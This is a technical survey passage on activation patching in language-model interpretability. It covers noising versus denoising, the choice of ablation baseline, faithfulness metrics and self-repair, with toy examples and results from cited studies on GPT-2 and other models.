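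Whether a patch counts as noising or denoising depends on which prompt is treated as clean. Copying an activation from the Colosseum run into the Space Needle run is noising if the behaviour of interest is "Seattle", and denoising if it is "Rome". Suppose a model outputs "Seattle" only when two components both carry information about the Space Needle, and "Rome" otherwise. The components then form an AND gate for "Seattle" and an OR gate for "Rome".

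Chen and colleagues use the gates to work out which parts of a circuit a search can leave out. In their toy example the output is (A₁ AND A₂) + (A₃ OR A₄), which equals 2 when all four inputs are 1. A circuit that keeps the full output in isolation needs A₁, A₂ and either A₃ or A₄. To bring the output to 0, a researcher has to remove A₃, A₄ and either A₁ or A₂. So a search for the smallest set that works alone will leave out A₃ or A₄, and a search for the smallest set whose removal destroys the behaviour will leave out A₁ or A₂, although all four inputs take part. Most automated methods for finding circuits use noising, and Chen and colleagues conclude that these methods recover OR gates only in part or not at all.

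### What a successful denoising takes for granted

Heimersheim and Nanda's second made-up example is a circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head in layer 0 copies the embedding of "Nobel" to the position of "Peace". A neuron in layer 1 responds to the mixture of the two embeddings and raises the logit of "Prize". No other component affects the completion, and the corrupted prompts consist of random words.

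Noising the head, the neuron or either embedding destroys the prediction, so each is necessary. Of these four, only the neuron restores the prediction when denoised. Its clean activation already contains the result of the copying, so the head can stay corrupted. Denoising the head does not restore the prediction, because the neuron also depends on "Peace", which the corrupted prompt has replaced.

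If the corrupted prompt replaces only "Nobel" and keeps "Peace", denoising the head restores "Prize", because the intact word supplies the other half of the neuron's input. The effect of denoising the head has gone from none to full, although the head and the circuit are the same. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend comparing such prompts to find which component depends on which word.

Denoising also relies on everything after the patched component. Patching single connections instead of whole components shows this. The toy circuit has three connections: from "Nobel" to the head, from the head to the neuron, and from "Peace" to the neuron. Denoising the two that start at the words is enough to restore the behaviour, because the head then computes its normal output and passes it on. If the experimenter instead corrupts every connection outside the circuit, the behaviour survives only if all three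 connections stay clean. Heimersheim and Nanda conclude that denoising identifies a cross-section of the circuit, a set of points through which the relevant information has to pass, while noising identifies parts of the circuit.

Causal tracing depends on both the relation and the later attention heads, because it corrupts only the subject and leaves them intact. Under these conditions, the clean state at the token "le" is sufficient to restore part of the answer, but the experiment provides no evidence that it would be sufficient on its own.

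### Three rungs of causal claims

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper about how far interpretability findings generalise, sort causal claims with a hierarchy from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. It has three rungs, and evidence from a lower rung does not justify a claim on a higher one. Their example is a model's refusal of harmful requests:

- Association: do certain activations predict whether the model refuses? A probe can establish that refusal is decodable from a layer, but not that the layer computes it.
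- Intervention: does changing those activations change how often the model refuses? A patching experiment can establish this for the prompts it covers, but not that the activations are the only mechanism or that the effect carries over to new attacks.
- Counterfactual: on one particular prompt where an attacker got the model to comply, what change in the activations would have made it refuse?

Joshi and colleagues place activation patching on the intervention rung. Researchers typically intervene on a set of components S, find that the behaviour changes, and then describe S as "the mechanism". In the view of Joshi and colleagues, such an experiment identifies a control handle, one way to change the output. Other components might work equally well, and the model might be able to produce the behaviour without S.

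Joshi and colleagues express this by saying that patching shows S to be sufficient but not necessary. This sense of "sufficient" is weaker than the two above, because it requires only that changing S shifts the average output. Noising one input of an AND gate would meet that standard, although the input is neither sufficient to restore the behaviour nor sufficient in isolation. Noising does provide evidence of necessity on the prompts tested. Joshi and colleagues partly concede this when they recommend running both directions as a practical step.

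To see how common such overstatement is, they examined 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and found that roughly half could be read as stronger than their evidence. A language model, Claude Opus 4.5, did the primary coding under human oversight, and the result depends on how one assigns verbs such as "encodes" to the three rungs. The figure therefore roughly indicates how common loose wording is, not how many findings are wrong.

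### Which counterfactuals a rerun settles

Joshi and colleagues also claim that counterfactuals about language models "remain largely unverifiable without controlled supervision". This seems inconsistent with the fact that anyone with access to the weights can rerun the model on the same prompt.

Joshi and colleagues base their argument on Pearl's three-step method for answering a counterfactual question. The first step is to infer all the hidden circumstances of the case from what happened, the second is to change the variable of interest, and the third is to work out the consequences with those circumstances held fixed. In their example, a language model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and the question is what it would have output if the activation at layer 5 had been the one it computes for "The Colosseum is in". They argue that patching performs only the second step,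 because the other two require a model of how the variables interact.

But a language model has hardly any hidden circumstances. As *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) notes, the input and the intervention together determine every activation and the output. The required model of how the variables interact is the network itself, and running it carries out the last step. One patched run therefore answers the Eiffel Tower question exactly, at the level of logits. (If the model picks its words by random sampling, the experimenter also has to reuse the same random draws.)

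Mueller, one of Joshi's co-authors, had made a similar point earlier in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024), where he said counterfactuals are easy to obtain in neural networks. Joshi and colleagues leave open the question of when patching and counterfactual reasoning coincide. They add that a counterfactual must specify what stays fixed. That is true, but here the experimenter can choose what to hold fixed, as when deciding whether to measure total or direct effects.

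Rerunning the model therefore shows whether a counterfactual is true if it specifies the prompt, the component, the replacement value and how later components may respond. For example, ablating S on a single prompt tests whether S is necessary on that prompt, which Joshi and colleagues express as the claim that the output would have been different with S set to zero.

Many counterfactuals that people care about leave out details that an intervention needs. "Without this component" does not specify a replacement value, and zero, an average and a value from another prompt may give different answers. To test "if the model had not recognised the request as harmful", a researcher would first have to establish which activations amount to recognising harm, and several quite different interventions might fit the description. "If the model had never read about the Space Needle" concerns the weights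 that a different training run would have produced, and rerunning the present model cannot produce them.

A patching result for one prompt is exact but may not hold for others. An average over many prompts can hide the effects on individual prompts. If a component raises the right answer's probability by 20 points on half the prompts and lowers it by 20 on the rest, its average effect is zero. Researchers already compute the individual effects to get the average, so they can report both.

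Joshi and colleagues' strongest point is about uniqueness. Calling S "the" mechanism requires ruling out other sets of components that would do the same. This is a large task even for GPT-2 small, whose 144 heads form 10,296 pairs and about 2 × 10⁴³ possible sets. The difficulty does not depend on the three rungs, and in an appendix Joshi and colleagues themselves attribute it to a failure to exclude alternatives rather than to evidence from too low a rung.

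### Overdetermined outputs

Testing components one at a time can miss causes when an effect is overdetermined, meaning that it has several causes, each of them enough to produce it. In an example that Mueller takes from the philosopher Ned Hall, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and the bottle breaks. It would still have broken if only one of them had thrown. So if a cause is something without which the effect would not have occurred, neither rock caused the bottle to break.

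The same can happen in a network when an activation saturates. Suppose a neuron has two inputs and its activation is 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), where z is −4 plus 8 for each active input. The activation is 0.018 with neither input active, 0.982 with one, and almost exactly 1 with both. When both are active, ablating either one lowers the activation by only 0.018, but ablating both lowers it by 0.982. A researcher who keeps only components above some minimum effect would probably discard both inputs. Inputs that can substitute for each other in this way may still have different functions. Mueller imagines one neuron that detects geographical terms and another that detects political ones, both of which promote the names of countries. The two would look interchangeable on a narrow set of prompts, but more varied prompts could distinguish them.

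Mueller distinguishes overdetermination from preemption, in which Suzy's rock breaks the bottle and Billy's would have broken it a moment later if hers had missed. Backup heads are a case of preemption. They are easier to find than overdetermining causes because ablating the main head changes what the backup head contributes, so a researcher can look for components that become important only after the ablation. In an overdetermined case, the second cause is already fully active, so ablating the first doesn't produce this change.

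Mueller's remedy is to intervene in both directions, ablating active components and injecting high activations into inactive ones. A component counts as a cause if either intervention has an effect. This extends the logic of noising and denoising to cases without a matched pair of prompts, and it finds both inputs of an OR gate.

Patching single components in both directions can still fail when each redundant route has several necessary parts. Let the output be (A AND B) OR (C AND D), with all four inputs at 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run. Noising A leaves C and D at 1, so the output stays at 1. Denoising A leaves B, C and D at 0, so the output stays at 0. By symmetry, patching any one input has no effect in either direction, although the four together determine the output. Chen and colleagues assume that each gate connects directly to the output, so their rules do not cover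 this case. Detecting it requires intervening on several components at once, for example by denoising A and B together.

How often this matters in practice is uncertain. In 2024, Mueller knew of no confirmed case of simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, and expected that causes usually add up, in which case each has a measurable effect. GPT-2 small can still do the IOI task after losing any one of its later MLP layers, but not after losing all of them. This is consistent with redundancy, but also with many small contributions that add up. Mueller still rejects the argument that missing a few components is acceptable, because if models encode some kinds of information more redundantly than others, single-component tests will systematically miss the more redundant kinds.

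A component can also affect another component and still show no effect on the answer. In Pythia 70M, a small open model, earlier work had found a direction in layer 3 that promotes the next item in a numbered list, but had found nothing that fed into it. Mueller repeated the search, measuring effects on that direction's activation instead of on the model's answer. This revealed a chain of earlier directions that respond to particular numbers, then to sequences of numbers, then to increasing sequences.

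### Reading the two results together

Chen and colleagues combine the two directions to sort connections into gates. Connections found only by noising belong to AND gates, those found only by denoising belong to OR gates, and those found by both belong to sums. Chen and colleagues caution that the cut-offs for a noticeable effect must match in the two experiments, or some parts of a sum will be misclassified as AND or OR. The table below applies the same reasoning to a single component. Each claim holds only for the prompts, replacement values and measure the researcher used. Calling a component "enough" also assumes that the unchanged part of the prompt is present and that later components work.

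| Noising the component | Denoising the component | Claim supported | Typical structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks the behaviour | Restores it | The output follows this component, whichever of the two runs surrounds it | A bottleneck, such as C in the AND and OR examples |
| Breaks the behaviour | No effect | The behaviour needs this component, but also something else that the corruption changed | AND |
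| No effect | Restores it | The component is enough to bring the behaviour back, but another route can replace it | OR |
| Weakens the behaviour | Restores it in part | The component contributes a share | Sum |
| No effect | No effect | None about its role: it may be irrelevant, identical in both runs, or important only in combination | No involvement, a shared component, or redundant routes with several necessary parts |

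## How the choice of corruption shapes the result

Researchers can remove a transformer component only by replacing its output with something else, so the measured effect is always relative to that replacement. A different replacement may change both the size of the effect and which components look important.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways that replacing an activation does damage. Deletion removes information that the original activation carried about the prompt, while spoofing inserts information that doesn't belong. The inserted information can make the model treat the prompt as a different one, or it can contradict information from other components and put later layers into a state that never occurred in training.

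Suppose a head adds 4 to the logit of "Seattle" when the prompt is about the Space Needle, and 4 to the logit of "Rome" when it is about the Colosseum. Replacing its output on the first prompt with its output on the second lowers the logit difference between "Seattle" and "Rome" by 8. Half of that drop comes from deleting the head's support for "Seattle" and half from spoofing support for "Rome", but a researcher could easily misreport the whole 8 as the head's contribution.

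### What each replacement removes

**Zero ablation** removes a component's entire output, including the constant part that later layers may rely on. If the component's normal outputs are all far from zero, it also gives those layers a value they have never received from that component.

**The mean** depends on which prompts go into the average. An average over sentences about landmarks keeps the information that the subject is a landmark, while an average over ordinary web text mostly loses it. The mean can also be a value that no prompt produces, such as 0 for a component that outputs 2 and −2 equally often.

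**Resampling** replaces the component's value with its value on another, randomly chosen prompt from the same task. The model produces this value in ordinary use, but it carries information about the wrong prompt. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) gives an example in which Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, had to say which of three sports a famous athlete plays. With mean values throughout the model, accuracy fell to roughly 33%, the rate expected from guessing. With values from a prompt about an athlete in another sport, it fell to 0%, because the model then favoured the other athlete's sport. The further fall to 0% is spoofing, since a model that has lost the relevant information should do no worse than guessing.

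**Gaussian noise**, as used in causal tracing, doesn't fully remove even the words it is applied to, because the experimenter adds it to their original embeddings instead of replacing those embeddings. The resulting vectors don't correspond to any word.

**A matched prompt** has the same number of tokens as the original and differs from it in one respect, such as "The Colosseum is in" in place of "The Louvre is in". Using it as the corruption removes only the information that differs between the two prompts.

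| Replacement | Removes | Leaves | Does the model normally produce this value? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Everything | Nothing | Often not |
| Mean | What varies across the reference prompts | What they share | Not necessarily |
| Resampled | Information specific to this prompt | What the task's prompts share, plus information about another prompt | Yes, on another prompt |
| Gaussian noise on words | Much of the model's ability to use those words | The other words, and a trace of the noised ones | No |
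| Matched prompt | The difference between the two prompts | Everything they share | Yes, on the matched prompt |

The last column concerns one value at a time, so it does not show whether the values form a normal combination. Li and Janson point out that the activations in a network nearly determine one another. A neuron's value, for example, can usually be recovered almost exactly from the other neurons in its layer. Almost any change to one activation therefore creates a combination that no prompt produces, even if every value in it is normal. This happens even with matched prompts, as when a run on "The Colosseum is in" contains one activation from "The Louvre is in". Researchers cannot avoid unusual internal states altogether, so they can only ask how much of the measured effect those states cause.

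### Angela Merkel and Joe Biden

Heimersheim and Nanda use the prompts "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" to show that patching misses whatever two prompts share. A toy model with invented numbers shows that what patching misses also depends on the measure used.

Component I identifies the politician and adds 3 to the logit of that person's country. Component T detects that the subject is a political leader, which implies that the answer is a country, and adds 5 to the logit of every country. The only candidates are "Germany", "America" and "the", which always has a logit of 4.

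| Change to the Merkel run | "Germany" | "America" | Logit difference | Probability of "Germany" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 5 | 3 | 94% |
| I takes its value from the Biden run | 5 | 8 | −3 | 5% |
| I set to zero | 5 | 5 | 0 | 42% |
| T takes its value from the Biden run | 8 | 5 | 3 | 94% |
| T set to zero | 3 | 0 | 3 | 27% |

Patching from the Biden run finds I but misses T. Zeroing T makes "the" the most likely answer but leaves the logit difference between the two countries at 3, so a researcher who measured only that difference would miss T in every row.

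Whether that is a fault depends on the question. It makes sense to leave T out when looking for where the model distinguishes Merkel from Biden, but finding the whole mechanism requires other prompts as well. Heimersheim and Nanda use "The Colosseum is in" to show how each replacement isolates a different property. An Italian version of the sentence isolates the language, "The Louvre is in" isolates the landmark, and changing "in the city of" to "in the country of" isolates which attribute the model looks up.

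### Noise and matched prompts on the same tasks

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared two ways of corrupting a prompt. One adds noise, as in causal tracing, and the other swaps in tokens from a matched prompt, which they call symmetric token replacement. For factual recall, they used 145 pairs of true statements with prompts of equal length but different answers, such as a pair about which cities the Eiffel Tower and the Kinkakuji Temple are in. GPT-2 XL gave the right answer an average probability of 49.0%. They corrupted the subject either with noise at three standard deviations or by swapping in the other subject, then restored the MLP outputs at the subject's last token, five layers at a time.

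The effects peaked clearly around layer 16 under noise, in line with causal tracing, but that peak hardly stood out under token replacement. Across window sizes, the highest value under noise was two to five times as large as under token replacement. Zhang and Nanda do not conclude that the noise result is an illusion, and noise does not always produce the sharper peak. On addition and subtraction in GPT-J, token replacement gave the sharper peak, by a factor of up to four, and on multiplication the two methods nearly agreed.

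The peak may be weaker because two landmarks have much in common. Noise may damage the information that the subject is a landmark at all, and restoring the MLPs can then recover both that information and the landmark's identity. Token replacement leaves the shared information intact, so only the identity remains to be restored. It also supplies a complete set of facts about the other landmark, which counteracts the restored MLPs. If this explanation is right, both measurements can be correct, but the larger effect from noise includes more than recall of the one fact.

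Zhang and Nanda ran 500 IOI prompts through GPT-2 small. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", they corrupted the second "John" with noise or by replacing it with "Mary", which makes "John" the right answer. Noise lowered the average probability of the right name from 0.481 to 0.129. They then restored one attention head at a time and counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average effect.

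They repeated this with logit difference, probability, and KL divergence as the measure. KL divergence measures how far the model's whole output distribution is from the one in the clean run. In the table, head 9.9 means head 9 of layer 9, counting from zero. The roles come from Wang and colleagues' earlier analysis.

| Head | Role | Detected under token replacement | Detected under noise |
|---|---|---|---|
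| 5.5 | Induction (continues repeated patterns) | All three measures | All three |
| 7.9, 8.6 | Steer name movers away from "John" | All three | All three |
| 8.10 | Steers name movers away from "John" | All three | Logit difference |
| 9.9 | Name mover | All three | Logit difference |
| 9.6, 10.0 | Name movers | None | None |
| 3.0 | Notices the repeated name | None | Logit difference, probability |
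| 0.10 | Notices the repeated name | None | Probability, KL divergence (as harmful) |
| 10.7 | Pushes against the right name | All three | All three |
| 11.10 | Pushes against the right name | Logit difference, KL divergence | All three |

With logit difference, the two corruptions give different results for only one head, 3.0. With the other measures the results differ more, and one result under noise looks plainly wrong. Head 0.10 detects that "John" occurs twice, which should help the model, but under noise the head appears to harm it. Zhang and Nanda found that the head's usual attention pattern largely disappeared under noise, perhaps because it takes the noisy embeddings as direct input.

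Zhang and Nanda give two further signs that noise disturbs the mechanism as well as removing information. On clean prompts, the name movers put an average of 0.58 of their attention on "Mary". Token replacement preserves this pattern with the two names exchanged, while noise leaves 0.26 on "Mary" and 0.21 on "John". This is weak evidence by itself, because a model that only lacked information about which name occurs twice might also divide its attention. Stronger evidence comes from restoring the heads that steer the name movers. This brought back the full logit difference under token replacement (1.04 on a scale where 1 is complete recovery), but only 0.49 under noise, so the noise must also have affected the output by some other route. Zhang and Nanda call their evidence tentative and recommend matched prompts wherever suitable ones exist.

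The table also shows that no method detected two of the name movers, 9.6 and 10.0. All six experiments corrupted the second "John". When Zhang and Nanda instead corrupted the first "John" and "Mary", most combinations of method and measure found all three name movers, but none found the heads that steer them. Which words were corrupted affected the result more than whether noise or replacement was used.

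On another task, GPT-2 small has to complete a year with a later one ("The war lasted from the year 1745 to the year 17"). Zhang and Nanda describe the heads found by token replacement and by noise as mostly disjoint, but their logit difference results overlap more than that suggests. Both corruptions found heads 7.10, 9.1 and 10.4, token replacement alone found two others, and noise alone found five. Noise also gave inconsistent results for head 6.1, which counted as harmful by logit difference and as helpful by probability.

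### The measure and the window

Probability, like accuracy, exaggerates effects when the candidate answers are almost equally likely. With two candidates, raising the logit difference from −1 to 1 increases the probability of the right answer from 27% to 73%, while an equal increase from 5 to 7 raises it only from 99.3% to 99.9%.

The choice of corruption affects the evidence for the claim that recall happens at the subject's last token. Zhang and Nanda added up the MLP effects over all layers and divided the total at the last subject token by the total at the middle subject tokens. Under token replacement, the ratio was 4.33 when measured by probability and 1.22 when measured by logit difference. Under noise, it was 1.74 by probability and 0.77 by logit difference, so by the second measure the middle tokens had a larger total effect than the last one.

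Probability also cannot fall below zero, which hides components that work against the right answer. In the IOI experiment with token replacement, the right name had a probability of only 0.03 in the corrupted run. Restoring a harmful head could therefore lower it by at most 0.03, and a head had to lower it by 0.027 to count as detected. Head 11.10 lowered it by 0.022 and was missed. Noise left the probability at 0.129, so restoring a harmful head could lower it further. When Zhang and Nanda replaced all the names with unrelated ones, the probability of the original answer fell to 0.0005, and the harmful heads were both missed by probability but still detected by logit difference.

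Logit difference can also mislead, as Heimersheim and Nanda describe. A corrupted run from a matched prompt strongly favours the wrong answer, so a patch that only breaks the model can look like a partial recovery. If the logit difference is 6 in the clean run and −6 in the corrupted one, a broken model that favours neither answer scores 0, which counts as half recovered. Checking the two logits separately reveals the false recovery, because the right answer's logit will not have risen.

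Zhang and Nanda tested what causal tracing's window of several layers contributes to its results. They restored each layer alone, added up the effects of neighbouring layers, and compared the sum with the effect of restoring the same layers together. With noise as the corruption and probability as the metric, as in the original study, the peak effect of restoring layers together was 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times the peak of the summed effects for windows of three, five and ten layers, respectively.

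Zhang and Nanda suggest that restoring a window of layers may keep corrupted information from flowing between them, or that several layers may together do something that none does alone. Measuring effects in probability can also make a window's effect larger than the sum of its layers' effects, even if the layers don't interact. Suppose five layers each add 1 to a logit difference that starts at −5. Restoring any one of them raises the right answer's probability by 1.1 points, so the sum is about 5.6 points. Restoring all five raises it by 49 points. This can't be the whole explanation, because Zhang and Nanda typically found a gap of at least 20% with logit difference as well. Still, a large effect from restoring a window is not evidence that any single layer in it has a large effect.

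### Choosing the least harmful constant

Since every replacement risks spoofing, Li and Janson propose to search for the one that does the least damage. They ask how well the model could do on a task without any information from the component. Optimal ablation sets the component to a single constant for all prompts, a\*, which gradient descent chooses to keep the model's predictions as close as possible to its normal ones:

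a\* = the value of a that minimises the average loss between the output with A := a and the normal output

Zero and the mean are also constants, so neither can give a lower loss than the best constant, a\*. Resampling draws values independently of the prompt, so its average loss is an average of the losses from many constants, which cannot be lower than the loss from a\*. Since a\* also carries no information about the prompt, any damage these methods do beyond that of a\* must be spoofing. The argument does not cover noise or matched prompts, because their values still depend on the original prompt and may carry information about it.

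On IOI in GPT-2 small, Li and Janson measured the loss from ablating each attention head and MLP layer with each method:

| Compared with | Loss under optimal ablation, as a share (median component) |
|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% |
| Resampling | 17.7% |
| Mean | 33.0% |
| Matched prompt | 88.9% |

For a typical component, about nine tenths of the damage from zeroing it came from inserting the zero vector rather than from losing the component's contribution. When the mean was inserted instead, it still caused two thirds of the damage. Optimal ablation also ranked the components most like matched prompts did, with a rank correlation of 0.907, compared with 0.825 for mean ablation and 0.590 for zero ablation. This makes it useful for tasks where no good matched prompt exists.

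Li and Janson also repeated causal tracing on GPT-2 XL, replacing the subject's embeddings with a trained constant instead of adding noise to them. The average probability of the right answer was 30.6% in the clean run, 12.3% under noise and 8.7% with the constant. They then restored attention outputs at the last token of the prompt, five layers at a time, and measured the share of the lost probability this recovered. The peak rose from 20.2% under noise to 42.6% with the constant, at layers 30 to 34. For windows centred on layers 15 to 23, the average recovery fell from 7.0% to 1.7%. The effects of single layers also became noticeable with the constant, and restoring attention layer 30, 32 or 34 alone recovered more than 8%.

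Training picks the constant that makes the restored run perform best, so the higher peaks are partly a result of the method. The low values in the middle layers are stronger evidence, because the same training could not raise them. They suggest that noise had produced small measured effects across layers that do little.

Optimal ablation does not remove spoofing entirely. If a component's output carries specific information on every prompt, any constant that replaces it will carry false information on most prompts. The trained constant might also activate a mechanism that the model doesn't normally use for the task. Li and Janson consider this unlikely for complex tasks, because dormant mechanisms would waste capacity. GPT-2 small's backup name mover heads weaken this argument somewhat, because they take over the name movers' role when those heads are ablated.

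### One circuit, many scores

The same problem arises when researchers test a whole circuit by ablating everything outside it. They report the circuit's faithfulness, which is the share of the full model's performance that remains. Wang and colleagues' IOI circuit preserved 87% of the logit difference. When Miller and colleagues recomputed that score with small changes to the procedure, it ranged from below 0% to above 100%.

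Wang and colleagues had replaced whole components with their means, except at the token positions where the circuit uses them. Replacing individual connections between components gave higher scores, with a median well over 100% when the test was also specific to the circuit's token positions. A score above 100% means that the circuit favors the right name more strongly than the full model does, which is awkward because this version of the test matches the proposed circuit most closely. Resampled values gave lower scores than means, though the difference was not statistically significant for connections. Ablating at every token position gave lower scores again.

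The circuit's score also depended on whether averaging came before or after dividing by the full model's result. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 4 and 0.5 on two prompts, and the circuit has 3 and 1. The ratio of the averages is 2 / 2.25, or 89%. The average of the ratios is (75% + 200%) / 2, or about 138%. Wang and colleagues used the first calculation, and the second gave substantially higher scores. Scores on individual prompts varied widely, and a few reached tens of thousands of percent, so a good average partly reflects errors that cancel.

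Miller and colleagues then studied tiny transformers that a compiler had built from known programs, so the correct circuits should be known. One model computes, at each position, the fraction of characters so far that are "x". One of its connections from the input to an attention head carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every prompt of a given length. Zeroing that connection destroys the position information, so by that test the connection belongs to the circuit, but resampling replaces the information with an identical copy, so by that test it does not. Earlier work had scored three automatic search methods, all based on resampling, against the circuit implied by zeroing, and the methods seemed to fail. All three scored perfectly against the circuit implied by resampling.

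Even a network whose program was known had no single correct circuit. Miller and colleagues conclude that the choice of replacement activations is part of the definition of the task. In indirect object identification (IOI), replacing activations with zeros suits a circuit that has to include the decision to output a name at all, while replacing them with their means suits a circuit that only has to choose the right name.

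Li and Janson found another sign of this when they ran an automated search for better IOI circuits. When they measured loss with mean, resampled or matched-prompt values, the search found circuits that were smaller than Wang and colleagues' and had 84 to 85% less loss. With optimal ablation, the best circuit of equal size had only 29% less. They take this as support for optimal ablation, arguing that a circuit built by careful analysis probably contains the important parts. That argument is reasonable but depends on the analysis being largely right.

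### Whether the model undoes part of a corruption

A corruption can also be too weak. Heimersheim and Nanda, citing Zhang and Nanda, report that a model may still give the right answer when the noise is only slightly below the level used in causal tracing. There is then little or nothing to restore, so every component looks unimportant.

Simple geometry makes this less surprising. If embedding values behaved like independent random numbers, adding noise with three times their standard deviation would leave a cosine similarity of 1/√(1 + 3²), or about 0.32, between the noisy vector and the original. GPT-2 XL's embeddings have 1,600 values, and two unrelated vectors of that size typically have a similarity within about 0.025 of zero. Comparing the noisy vector with the whole vocabulary would therefore still identify the original word, even though the noise makes the word hard for the model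 to use.

Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, studied how models process corrupted input. They trained small transformers without MLPs only on intact number sequences, such as 2, 4, 6, 8, and then tested them on sequences with some of the numbers replaced. Their 10-layer model still predicted the next number correctly half the time when 40% of the sequence was corrupted. They also deleted, replaced or misspelled words in questions to five language models with 1 to 32 billion parameters.

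The researchers patched clean activations into corrupted runs to track the recovery. In the first layer of the 10-layer model, patching a corrupted position had about 20 times the effect of patching an intact one. By the fourth or fifth layer, patching an intact position had the larger effect, and in late layers nearly all the effect came from patching the final position, where the model makes its prediction. The larger models showed the same shift. When the 10-layer model kept its answer despite the corruption, its final-position state stayed close to the clean one, with a cosine similarity of about 0.95 across layers. When it lost the answer, the similarity fell to about 0.40 by the last layer.

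These results indicate that a model can undo much of a corruption's effect on its answer, but not that it erases the corruption. In the larger models, a probe could tell corrupted from clean prompts almost perfectly from the earliest layers. The results also bear only indirectly on patching. Garg and Beck chose corruptions that leave the right answer unchanged, and the remaining numbers in a sequence still determine the next one. In causal tracing, the landmark hidden by the noise can't be inferred from the words "is in the city of", so any recovery has to rely on the trace of the name that the noise leaves behind.

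When a model recovers from the corruption, the corrupted baseline rises and a patch has less to restore. How much it recovers varies between prompts, so an average can mix prompts where the corruption worked with prompts where the model had largely recovered.

Garg and Beck also measured what happens as an activation moves away from its normal value. They set the final-position state to points on the line between its clean and corrupted values and compared the change in the answer's logit with a linear prediction. A quarter of the way along, the prediction was close for all prompts. At the corrupted end, the error was several times larger on prompts where the model failed than on those where it recovered. A large displacement can therefore have effects that are not apparent from a small one, which is a reason to distrust replacements far from anything the model normally computes.

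### Findings that survive a change of baseline

The size of an effect usually changes with the replacement, so a better test is whether the same components appear with the same sign. In the IOI experiments, heads 5.5, 7.9, 8.6 and 10.7 did so under both corruptions and all three measures. In a small model that completes the documentation of Python functions, Zhang and Nanda found the same two heads under every combination of corruption and measure, and earlier work had independently identified them as the heads that copy the answer. This agreement is hard to explain as an artefact of one replacement, because noise and matched prompts disturb a model in different ways.

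Agreement on a negative result is weaker evidence than agreement on a positive one. All six experiments failed to detect name movers 9.6 and 10.0, but both appeared when other words were corrupted. A negative result shows only that a component is unimportant for the difference that the corruption introduced.

Disagreement between two corruption methods does not always discredit a finding. In the compiled transformer, zeroing a connection had an effect and resampling it did not, as expected if the connection carried only position information. Together, the two results reveal more about the connection than either does alone. The result for head 0.10, however, is probably an artefact, because the information that noise removes gives no reason to expect a helpful head to become harmful, and the head's attention pattern had broken down. A researcher can tell the two cases apart by writing down,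 before running the second experiment, what each replacement removes and which components should therefore change.

By these standards, the causal tracing result holds up only in part. Restoring middle-layer MLPs at the subject has a clear effect under noise, but the peak is two to five times smaller when the corruption swaps in another subject instead. The special importance of the last subject token depends heavily on measuring effects in probabilities, and part of the peak's height comes from restoring several layers at once. The evidence for the late attention layers at the end of the prompt is stronger, since their peak grew sharper when Li and Janson replaced the noise with a trained constant.

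## How other components compensate for an ablation

After an ablation, the outputs of later components may change and make up for part of the loss. This self-repair can make an important component look unimportant. Researchers have seen self-repair with zero, mean and resample ablation, so choosing a better replacement value does not remove the problem.

### Name movers and their backups

Wang and colleagues found self-repair in the IOI circuit of GPT-2 small when they mean-ablated the three name movers (heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0). Other heads, which they called backup name movers, began to promote the correct name, "Mary". The two heads they called negative name movers (10.7 and 11.10), which normally suppress the correct name, suppressed it less.

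Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured this compensation again in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, using zero ablation. On their prompts, the right name's logit is normally 2.57 higher than the wrong name's. Removing all three name movers lowered this difference by only 0.28, to 2.29, while the combined direct contribution of eight backup heads to the difference rose from 0.57 to 1.68.

To test whether the backups were responsible, Gong and colleagues removed the name movers again while holding the backups at their normal outputs. The lead fell by a further 0.57. By this measure the name movers matter about three times as much as the first experiment suggested, and even that is probably too low. The backups' direct contribution had risen by 1.11, but preventing that rise lowered the lead by only about half as much, so other components must have compensated too. The negative name movers are likely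 candidates, since they suppress "Mary" less when other components support it less.

Removing the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. Ablating them separately underestimates what each group contributes, as it would for the two inputs of an OR gate, because the backups replace the name movers when those are removed and do little while the name movers are intact.

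### The Hydra effect on factual prompts

McGrath and colleagues found the same pattern in factual recall, using a 32-layer model with 7 billion parameters from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They gave it 1,209 prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". At the last token of each prompt, they compared each layer's direct effect on the logit of the model's top answer with its total effect. They measured the total effect by resample ablation, with 15 replacement prompts per case because results from single replacements varied widely.

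McGrath and colleagues found that, for most prompts and layers, the total effect of an ablation was smaller than the direct effect. One would expect it to be at least as large, since an ablation removes the layer's own contribution and may also damage later layers that rely on it. In one example, after they ablated attention layer 18, attention layer 20 contributed more to the answer than it had before. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when somebody cuts one off.

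In a normal run, late MLP layers often lower the logit of the model's top answer, an effect McGrath and colleagues call erasure. When an ablation removed the attention output that had promoted the answer, these MLPs also compensated, by lowering its logit less.

Ablating a component can leave the output unchanged either because another component replaces its contribution or because another component was already cancelling it. Suppose component A adds 4 to the logit of "Seattle". In one model, component B is a backup that adds nothing while A is intact and adds 4 when A is ablated, so the two together add 4 both before and after the ablation. In another model, B always subtracts whatever A adds, so their total is 0 both before and after, and A never had any net influence on the answer.

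McGrath and colleagues measured overall compensation by adding up the changes in the direct effects of all later layers. Compensation was most regular after ablations of attention layer 23, where a linear fit on the layer's direct effect explained 92% of the variance in compensation. After ablations in the middle layers, later attention layers and MLPs that erased less together restored about 70% of the lost logit, so a layer with a direct effect of 2 logits would have a total effect of about 0.6. After ablations in earlier layers, much of the compensation came from later attention, whereas after ablations of layer 23 nearly all of it came from MLPs erasing less.

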